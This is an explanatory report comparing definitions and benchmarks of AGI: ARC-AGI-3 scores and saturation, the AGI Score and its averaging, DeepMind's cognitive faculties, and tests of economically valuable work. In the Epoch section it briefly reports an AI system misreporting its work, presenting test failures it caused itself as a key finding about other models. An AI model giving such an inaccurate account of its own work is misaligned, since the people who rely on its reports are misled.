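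The Decoder reported that Sol scored 38.3% with these settings, above Opus 5's 30.2% under official conditions. The comparison is doubtful because OpenAI probably used different games or conditions. If 38.3% is triple the earlier score, that score was about 13%, but Sol's official score was 7.8%. Chollet replied that letting companies choose their own settings creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

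By September the foundation had adopted the Provider Adapter harness alongside the Standard one. This changed its practice, but the reason for rejecting the Duke harness does not apply to the adapter, which manages memory and has no strategies for ARC games. The launch paper had also predicted that companies would build the most general harness ideas into their own products.

Astra's results suggest that memory was its main problem with the Standard harness. Its score with that harness varied widely with how much it reasoned, but with the adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including "none". On games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter, presumably because it did not have to keep working out the same things. The foundation runs each test only once, so the small differences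 between adapter scores mean little.

The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because each model gets the same interface and has to choose what to write down. Adapter scores also reflect the quality of each company's memory software. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players had no notepad but remembered their earlier thinking, while the Standard harness gives a model a notepad but erases its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions, and Astra's 62.7% falls short of that criterion.

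### Saturation within eight months

It took about five years for a model to come close to saturating ARC-AGI-1, 16 months for one to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and six months for one to reach 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. By the eighth month, three companies had models above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. Either models became much better at learning unfamiliar games, or developers prepared them for games of this kind, or both.

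*ARC-AGI-3* describes how such preparation could work. A developer has a model invent puzzles and solve them, checks the answers, trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeats this millions of times. The private puzzles would still be new to the model, but it would have practised on so many similar ones that it would hardly need to adapt. In Chollet's terms, the model would have gained its skill from experience that the score does not count.

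The foundation believes that this happened with versions 1 and 2, deliberately or by accident. Its main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC material, but it does not show how much that material raised the score. *ARC Prize 2025* concedes that the foundation cannot tell.

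For version 3, the foundation made the private games unlike the public ones. It also bars companies from keeping test data and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of overfitting, where a system is tuned so closely to particular material that it does worse on anything else. These precautions help against developers that memorise the public games or obtain the private ones. They would do less to expose developers that built thousands of their own instruction-free games for practice, because this could raise both scores together. The gap is also hard to interpret because the launch paper described the public games as easier than the private ones, while the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

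There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on lookalike games. The replays support the view that it learned during play. It noted where objects were, what the controls did and which steps came next, in a shorthand it made up for each game. But a model with a lot of practice at similar games might take equally good notes. A better defence is that people also come to the test with years of experience of games and puzzles, so some general preparation is fair for both, though it is hard to decide how much. Developers could help by disclosing whether they trained on such games, and a test in a very different format would show whether the ability carries over.

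Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, noted that Astra came third in a broader intelligence ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. This is a reason not to treat a lead on ARC-AGI-3 as a lead in general ability. It doesn't refute the ARC result, since a system can learn quickly and still know less than another.

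The foundation had warned at the launch of version 3 that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this after Astra's result, pointing out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. This is consistent with its definition of AGI, because a system that learns 55 small games as efficiently as people do has not shown that it can learn every skill a human can, such as running a school or, if the definition is taken literally, riding a bicycle.

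It also means that no single benchmark can confirm AGI under this definition, although failing one can count against it. In 2024 Chollet proposed a different criterion, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That depends partly on the ingenuity of the task designers, who may miss such tasks even if they exist. For its next benchmark the foundation is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, neither of which is easy for ordinary people. Testing them could be valuable, but it would no longer measure the gap that Chollet described. If the foundation chose them because it could no longer find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, that would be evidence by his criterion that the gap had closed.

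## Matching the range of human mental abilities

ARC-AGI-3 covers one mental task, learning an unfamiliar game. Another way to define AGI is to list human mental abilities and require a system to match people in each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten abilities and expresses the result as a percentage. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different list of ten and a method for comparing systems to a sample of people.

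### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Psychologists have been giving people mental tests for more than a century. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but scores on some tests are more closely correlated than scores on the rest. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits is usually also good at repeating a list of words, but may be only average at rotating shapes in their head. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain such patterns.

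The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines the results of many of these analyses and arranges abilities in three levels. General intelligence, at the top, represents what all the tests have in common. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed. These divide into dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span or finding a path through a maze by eye. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or not.

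The theory describes how people differ, so its groupings of abilities may not hold for machines. An adult who can multiply large numbers in their head can almost certainly follow a simple story, but a calculator can do the multiplication without being able to follow the story. One ability is therefore weaker evidence of another in a machine than in a person, which is a reason to test machines on all of them. Whether a test made for people measures the same ability in a machine is a separate question.

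### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Their 33 authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. They adapted ten abilities from the theory, made each worth 10%, and called the total the AGI Score. A system with 100% is AGI. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

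| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out the chance that a flight is overbooked | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
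| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a story read days earlier | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

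GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Of the 43 points it missed, 30 were for narrower skills on which it scored zero. These included all ten points for storing memories, seven for speed and four for not inventing facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can score a system with the best tests available at the time. Some tasks have numerical standards, such as at least 90% on two named benchmarks for planning and more than 95% on a set of competition problems for geometry. Graders should also reword questions or write similar ones, in case the developer trained the system on the originals.

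Graders can replace a test that has become too easy, so the definition is harder to saturate than a benchmark. This freedom also makes scores harder to compare, because two people may reach different totals for the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

"A Definition of AGI" accepts that other weights would be defensible. In people, reasoning about new problems strongly predicts performance on other mental tasks, which might justify giving it more weight. But this may not be true of AI systems, so the paper weights the abilities equally to avoid assuming which ones matter most. Equal weights are still a choice, and the weights for narrower skills are harder to defend. Planning a series of actions is worth 1%, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, though an employer choosing between two systems would rarely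 value these equally.

The weights affect how far a system seems to be from AGI, but not whether it is AGI. As long as every ability has some weight, a system reaches 100% only by getting full marks in all ten.

### Strengths that hide missing abilities

A system can sometimes use one ability to make up for the lack of another. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and give two examples, both involving memory.

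The first is the use of a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Programmers who want a model's help with a large project often give it the entire code in every session, because the model remembers nothing from the previous one. The model then seems to know the project well, but in the terms of the AGI Score, it is using working memory in place of long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is slow and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and stops working for tasks that depend on days or weeks of experience. They suggest that a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model as it learns.

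Web search is their other example. A model that looks up facts will invent fewer of them, but the search hides that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training. It also hides that the model has no memory of private experiences, such as last week's conversation with a client, which a search engine can't retrieve.

One objection is that people also look things up. We don't usually think a lawyer who checks a statute before answering has a defective memory. Someone buying legal advice cares only about the quality of the answer, and a model with good search may give better answers than one that relies on recall. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is stronger as a prediction about new situations. If a workaround fails when the experience becomes too long or too private, a test that permits the workaround on short tasks will overestimate what the system can do on long ones.

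The tests of long-term storage are designed to rule this out. The questions must come in a new session, with external tools switched off, typically after the system has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience. In one test, the system reads a 3,000-word story and later answers questions about its plot. In others, it has to use a cipher it learned earlier, match names to faces, or follow a user's preference for the Oxford comma without a reminder.

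### How much a single weakness should count

The AGI Score is an ordinary average of ten ability scores, so a system that remembers nothing can still reach 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that averaging is wrong because it lets strength in one ability offset failure in another.

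The geometric mean is a stricter alternative. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Out of 100, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average is 57, but their geometric mean is 0 because the memory storage score is 0. GPT-4's geometric mean is also 0, so this measure shows no progress between the two models.

Fourati wants a measure between these extremes. The ordinary and geometric means both belong to a family of averages,

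M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

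| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58, not 57. GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0. The figure of 16 comes from replacing zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula does not break down. That 16 has little meaning, since a replacement 100 times smaller would reduce it to about 10. The choice of replacement affects the final 24% much less.

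The case for penalising imbalance is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory. Someone with severe amnesia may reason well and still be unable to hold most jobs. This dependence is a good reason to report weaknesses prominently, but it does not show how large the penalty should be. Under Fourati's measure, a system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score about 38%, less than a system with 40% in everything. Most people would find the first system far more useful, and might also call it more intelligent.

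The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for transcribing speech and none for judging music. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within that ability, the 60% falls to nearly zero. Fourati takes this as evidence that even 24% is too generous, but it could equally be evidence that the geometric mean is too harsh, since dividing abilities into more and narrower skills gives any system more chances to score zero.

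As further support, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% in two versions. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are different quantities. Leading models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but that alone does not mean they are 90% of the way to AGI.

Fourati also applied the formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 67%. None of these benchmarks measures lasting memory, which probably accounts for much of the difference between this score and GPT-5's 24%. Fourati acknowledges that such a score reflects only the abilities its benchmarks test.

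Anyone who defines AGI as a score of 100% in all ten abilities can use either average, because both reach 100% only when every score does. The dispute is about how to describe systems that score lower.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score. They argue that earlier tests of progress toward AGI, including the AGI Score, leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. The second criticism is partly fair. Some standards in the AGI Score come from human results, such as 86% on a test of deduction, but those results come from separate studies rather than from one group of people who took all the tests.

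Their list draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science in general. It has eight basic faculties and two that combine several of the others, problem solving and social cognition. It overlaps with the AGI Score but divides abilities differently:

| | AGI Score | DeepMind framework |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing and hearing | Two separate abilities | Both part of perception |
| Producing text, speech and actions | Spread across several abilities | One faculty, generation |
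| Knowledge of facts | A separate ability | Part of memory |
| Memory | Three abilities: working, storage, retrieval | One faculty |
| Learning | Mostly part of memory storage | A separate faculty |
| Reasoning | One ability, including planning | One faculty, with planning under executive functions |
| Attention | Not a separate ability | A separate faculty |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | Not a separate ability | A separate faculty |
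| Social cognition | Spread across several abilities | A separate faculty |
| Mathematics | A separate ability | Not a separate faculty |
| Speed | A separate ability | Measured alongside the ten faculties |

These differences matter for language models, which do best at school subjects. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics make up almost a third of the AGI Score. In the DeepMind framework, factual knowledge is one part of one faculty, and a model also has to do well at attention and metacognition. A system that learned more mathematics could therefore improve its AGI Score a great deal while hardly changing its DeepMind profile.

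Both lists are based on human abilities, but an AI system may have useful abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of LiDAR perception, which measures distances with laser light. They also expect that some aspects of human cognition will turn out not to matter for machines, and they call their list a starting point. A list based on people is a reasonable way to judge whether a system has human-level breadth, but a poor way to describe everything the system can do.

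The framework has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private. An independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. The evaluators then give the same tasks to a representative sample of educated adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. These ten percentiles form the system's cognitive profile.

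Burnell and colleagues want each percentile to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. A percentile is uncertain because a task may be badly written or depend on a faculty other than the one it is meant to measure, and because the same model may give a different answer when asked again. If a system is estimated to be at the 55th percentile but could plausibly be anywhere from the 40th to the 70th, evaluators cannot tell whether it is better than the typical person.

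A low percentile in any of the ten faculties would show that the system cannot match human generality. High percentiles in all ten would be strong evidence that it can, but Burnell and colleagues do not name a level at which a system becomes AGI. The three profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems.

### The contest for new tests

The tests have to be written before anyone can produce a real profile. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June.

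Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize in the executive-functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two creators, describes the work. In half of the games, the player chooses each turn between gathering resources and building a farm that will produce them later. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a new plan. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days of game time on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", but chose to finish the farm anyway and lost its chance to recover.

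The other games are battles in which the player has to find out which creatures are strong against which. Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, found an ideal match on its third turn but kept retesting worse ones until about turn 13. When the rules then reversed, it didn't look for a new match. A person watching either game would probably recognise the mistake, which makes these failures more informative than a low score alone.

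Five people tried the games and found them easy, which suggests that the games are not unreasonably hard, but five is far too small a sample to calculate percentiles. The creator also acknowledges that a model's score may depend on how the instructions are worded, and that there is little evidence that success in such games predicts success at real work.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry in the same track, which asked models to schedule staff for shifts. Each answer is scored from 0 to 100 against the best possible schedule, which a standard program calculates. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 100 to 53.8, and GPT-5.4's from 97.7 to 31.2. These results show where each model's planning begins to fail, but not how the models compare with people,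 few of whom could fill 3,360 slots well by hand.

Both entries therefore contribute to the first stage of the framework but not the second, and the models they tested are no longer the strongest. In November, Kelly (2026) announced in *Humanity's First Exam* another Google test, which measures the reliability of language models on 544 prompts, and another Kaggle contest.

### How few people are above average at everything

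A profile of percentiles in ten abilities can be used to ask how many people would pass a given standard. The share of people above the median in all ten would be 1 in 1,024 if the abilities were independent, rising to half if each person ranked the same in all ten.

Suppose a person's score in each ability is the sum of two equally important parts, one shared by all ten abilities and one specific to that ability. Any two abilities then have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always go together. A person is above the median in all ten only if the shared part outweighs the worst of the ten specific parts. This is as likely as a particular runner winning a race between eleven equally good runners, so the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

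If the correlation between each pair of ten abilities is about 0.5, about ten out of eleven people fall below the median in at least one of them. A rule that AGI must reach the human median in all ten would therefore set a standard that most people don't meet.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in every faculty can match at least half of the human sample, which is true for each faculty separately but not for all of them together, because different people fall below the median in each one. If scores in different faculties had correlations of 0.5, a system exactly at every median would do at least as well as 9% of people in every faculty, and another 9% would do at least as well as the system in every faculty. The remaining 82% would be better than the system in some faculties and worse in others.

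If a system scored at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties and the abilities were independent, almost 10% of people would still beat it in at least one. Positive correlations between the abilities make that share smaller.

The AGI Score sets a higher standard than the median in some places. Full marks for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) require performance at the 90th percentile of a human population, which would exclude about nine people in ten. Full marks also require undergraduate probability and the ability to generate a realistic short video, which nobody can do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient individual, not just someone with a degree. That standard is coherent, but "well-educated adult" is a misleading name for it, and a system could fall well short of 100% while doing better overall than most graduates.

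"Human-level" can therefore mean that a system is about as capable as a typical person, with its own strengths and weaknesses, or that it has no weakness compared with a typical person. The second standard is much harder to meet. Both lists use it because they are meant to show whether a system could take on any task a person can. It is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants to know whether a system is as capable as an ordinary colleague.

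### Memory and invented facts since GPT-5

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other tests give some indication of which zero scores have changed.

One of them was for adaptation, the ability to discover a rule from feedback and drop it when it stops working. Hendrycks and colleagues test this with a card-sorting task, which they note is related to ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which suggests that current models could earn the point, although it is worth only 1%. Visual reasoning had also begun to improve soon after GPT-5. Full marks for it require more than 80% on each of five tests, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4% on the chart-reading test, according to figures that Fourati reproduces.

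AA-Omniscience, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, gives more direct evidence on invented facts. It records how often a model guesses when it does not know an answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. So a model can rank near the top for general ability and still guess on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly.

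These rates are not directly comparable with the AGI Score's standard, a hallucination rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis calculates its rates as a share of only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest has a rate of 50% by this method, but it gives wrong answers to only 5% of all the questions. Argon's 4% means it was wrong on at most 4% of all questions, so it might well meet the standard. If SimpleQA had the same questions, Astra would have to answer more than 90% of them correctly to meet the standard.

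A low rate of invented facts is also not enough by itself. A model that refused every question would never invent a fact, but it would be useless as a source of knowledge. The AGI Score is meant to capture the combination of knowing a lot and recognising when one doesn't know, and the second ability arguably belongs under metacognition in DeepMind's list.

The evidence on lasting memory is less direct. Astra's much higher ARC-AGI-3 score with the Provider Adapter harness shows that better memory software can remove a serious weakness within a task. But Hendrycks and colleagues would count such software as a workaround. A game is also much shorter than the days of experience in their tests, and it doesn't require the system to recall anything in a new session.

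How an AI system rates on longer-lasting memory may depend on what counts as part of the system. Suppose an assistant writes notes after every conversation and reads them before the next one, so it could remember a shopping list or a preference for the Oxford comma. Under the AGI Score's rules, a grader who considers the notes an external tool would switch them off, and the assistant might score zero. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system and measure only how well it keeps track of information over time, so the same assistant could do well.

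Their approach is better for judging what people can rely on the assistant to do, if the test is long enough. Notes that work for a shopping list may fail after a month of meetings, when the assistant must work out which of thousands of entries matter and which are out of date. Burnell and colleagues include forgetting outdated information among the abilities to test. Evaluators could settle much of the disagreement by allowing notes and increasing the amount of experience until either the assistant or the human comparison group begins to fail.

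## Doing most economically valuable work

Some definitions of AGI are based on what work a system can do, regardless of how it does it. An employer may likewise not care whether an AI assistant remembers last month's meetings or looks them up in its notes. The best known of these definitions is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

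The charter doesn't list the work or specify a test. OpenAI has also begun to emphasize the idea less. In April 2026, Altman published new principles that focus more on the present and less on a future AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But researchers still use definitions close to the charter's.

### What the charter's words require

A translation program can be better than any human translator and still need someone to choose the documents, check the layout and talk to the client. The charter requires "highly autonomous" systems but leaves open how much of this work they must do themselves. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND use a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), but they drop the autonomy requirement and accept performance equal to a human's. They point out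 that such a system could count as AGI without being able to pursue goals independently, an ability that raises many of the safety concerns.

The word "systems" is ambiguous too. If it covers a collection of separate programs, a company could build AGI by writing one narrow program for each occupation, though few people would call the result general.

The charter leaves open whether a system must "outperform humans" who are typical workers or the best ones, and whether those workers can use AI themselves. An accountant with a current language model is probably harder to beat than one with a calculator, so a baseline of people using the latest tools would rise with every new model.

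The phrase "most economically valuable work" needs a date because the work people do changes. Two centuries ago most people worked on farms, and machines now plough and harvest far faster than people can. A collection of farm machines might come close to meeting the definition if it were judged against the work of 1800. If the definition always covers only the work people are still paid to do, it excludes work that machines have taken over, and the remaining work is by selection the kind that machines do badly.

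### Other definitions based on work

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which the AGI Society lists among proposed tests for general intelligence. A machine passes by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the fraction of jobs it can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson wanted a general system that could learn many jobs, rather than a special program for each.

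Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", but the term has two meanings. Sarma and colleagues trace one to a 2016 paper by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which it means machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Katja Grace and colleagues use it for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their survey also asked about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

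| Definition | Unit | Standard | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Better than humans | Most |
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs | Acceptable | Reported as a fraction |
| High-level machine intelligence (Müller and Bostrom) | Professions | As good as a typical person | Most |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Tasks | Better and cheaper | All |
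| Full automation of labour | Occupations | Better and cheaper | All |

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The 69-year gap is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires deployment in the economy, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions.

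The wording is a more likely explanation. Respondents may read "task" as something small, such as writing an email, and "occupation" as everything a nurse or a plumber does in a career. The gap was even wider in the previous year's survey, where the medians were 2060 and 2164. A forecast date for AGI therefore means little unless the reader knows how the question was worded.

### How the choice of weights changes the verdict

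Suppose an economy has four kinds of work, with the following invented figures:

| Work | Share of workers | Share of wages | Is the system better? | Is it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and finance | 15% | 32% | Yes | Yes |
| Office administration and customer service | 25% | 22% | Yes | No |
| Management and teaching | 10% | 16% | No | No |
| Building, cleaning and care | 50% | 30% | No | No |

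The last row is mainly physical work. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, would leave it out, because their definition covers only "economically useful cognitive work". These are the shares of work at which the system beats people:

| What counts | By wages | By number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| All work | 54% | 40% |
| Mental work only | 77% | 80% |
| All work, and the system must be cheaper | 32% | 15% |
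| Mental work only, and the system must be cheaper | 46% | 30% |

If "most" means more than half, the system qualifies as AGI in three of the eight cases. Weighting by wages favors the system because it is good at well-paid work. Counting tasks instead of workers would give another answer, which would depend on how finely someone divided the work. For example, answering the phone and removing an appendix could each count as one task.

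The system may also change wages. If competition from it halved wages in the two kinds of work it does well, their share of all wages would fall from 54% to 37%, and the system would no longer count as AGI even though it had not got any worse. Fixing the wage weights at a stated date would avoid this.

The charter does not mention cost. A system that does a surgeon's work at ten times the price has the ability, but hospitals would have little reason to use it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify using for many tasks. But prices can fall quickly, so if the definition included cost, the same model might come to qualify as AGI just because it got cheaper.

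### How work benchmarks are built and graded

No one can test a system on the whole economy, so benchmark designers choose samples of work. Recent scores include:

| Benchmark | Work tested | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, original version | Tasks from 44 occupations | Grok 4.6 | 86.0% |
| GDPval, extended version | Tasks from 44 occupations | Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
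| AutomationBench | Tasks in business software | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from one research organisation | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% |

The percentages are not comparable, because some are shares of tasks completed and others give credit for parts of a task.

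OpenAI based GDPval on work done in occupations from nine major sectors of the US economy. In its original method, professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, produced an extended version. The top five models on its leaderboard scored 13 to 27 points lower on the extended version than on the original. Of the five, Fable 5 had the lowest score on the original but the highest on the extended version.

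Harder tasks could explain the lower scores, but they don't obviously explain why the models' ranking changed. Developers may have tuned some models to the public tasks more than others. Mercor has a commercial interest in persuading developers that public tests are not enough, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, each with a client's brief, input files and the work of a paid professional. One project is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a new stone, and another is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score has risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8%, or 38 projects out of 240. Some of that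 rise may come from a better harness, which gave the newer models a second AI agent to criticise their drafts.

A system could outperform professionals on this test without scoring 100%. If two equally good freelancers did every project and the evaluators always picked a winner, each would win about half the time. Fable 5 still scores far below half. The projects are weighted toward design, video and architecture, so a low score does not rule out better results in other fields, such as accounting.

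The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which it calibrated on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. Proper grading requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which current AI systems do badly. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model. A judge that looked only at the picture would not have seen how crude the 3D model was.

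AutomationBench uses a program instead of a judge to grade agents. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent uses 47 tools to work with simulated inboxes, calendars and customer records, and the program checks whether the records end up in the right state. This method can check whether an agent updated a customer's address, but not whether it wrote a good advertisement.

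OpenAI reported Astra's scores on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* describes a University of California, Berkeley study, apparently of Agents' Last Exam, in which models scored below 25% overall and averaged 2.6% on the hardest tasks. The difference between these scores and Astra's may reflect progress since GPT-5.5, which the study tested, but the two sets of scores may also use different rules.

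Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about the same context as a new employee would have, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

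The 65% score means that the leading models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) considers this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the models it was testing that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including these two newer ones, met Epoch's standard.

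The test's average understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because it leaves out work that AI has already taken over. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to find what AI still can't do.

GDPx covers fields where Kan and colleagues expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and biology, and leaves out others, such as government and real estate. They think AI's effects are too uneven to select fields by their share of the economy, as they say GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. Their selection is good for comparing leading models but poor for testing a definition that requires "most" work. Models also refuse some biology and cybersecurity tasks for safety reasons, which lowers some scores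 without showing that the models can't do the work.

### Doing tasks, holding a job and replacing workers

A job is more than a series of separate tasks. An office manager has to notice that a supplier is late, decide whether the delay matters more than the payroll, and remember who needs to approve the replacement order. The ORGWorld benchmark tests models on this in simulated nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and organisational rules apply. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

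If each day were independent, a worker who succeeded on 69.6% of days would get through a five-day week without a failure only about 16% of the time. People have bad days too, so showing that Fable 5.2 is worse than an employee would require a human baseline. Still, the calculation shows why a system that can do most tasks may need close supervision.

A system that can't do all of any job could still reduce the number of workers needed. Suppose ten people each spend 90% of their time on reports that AI can write and 10% on meetings that it can't handle. If the meetings could be scheduled so that they didn't overlap, one person could attend them all, and the employer might not need the other nine, even though AI couldn't fully automate any of the ten jobs.

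Employers may also leave a capable system unused for years. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in ordinary products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects society. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across manufacturing. AI could spread faster because it is software, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But using a chatbot is easier than reorganising a company around it, and some work legally requires a licensed person.

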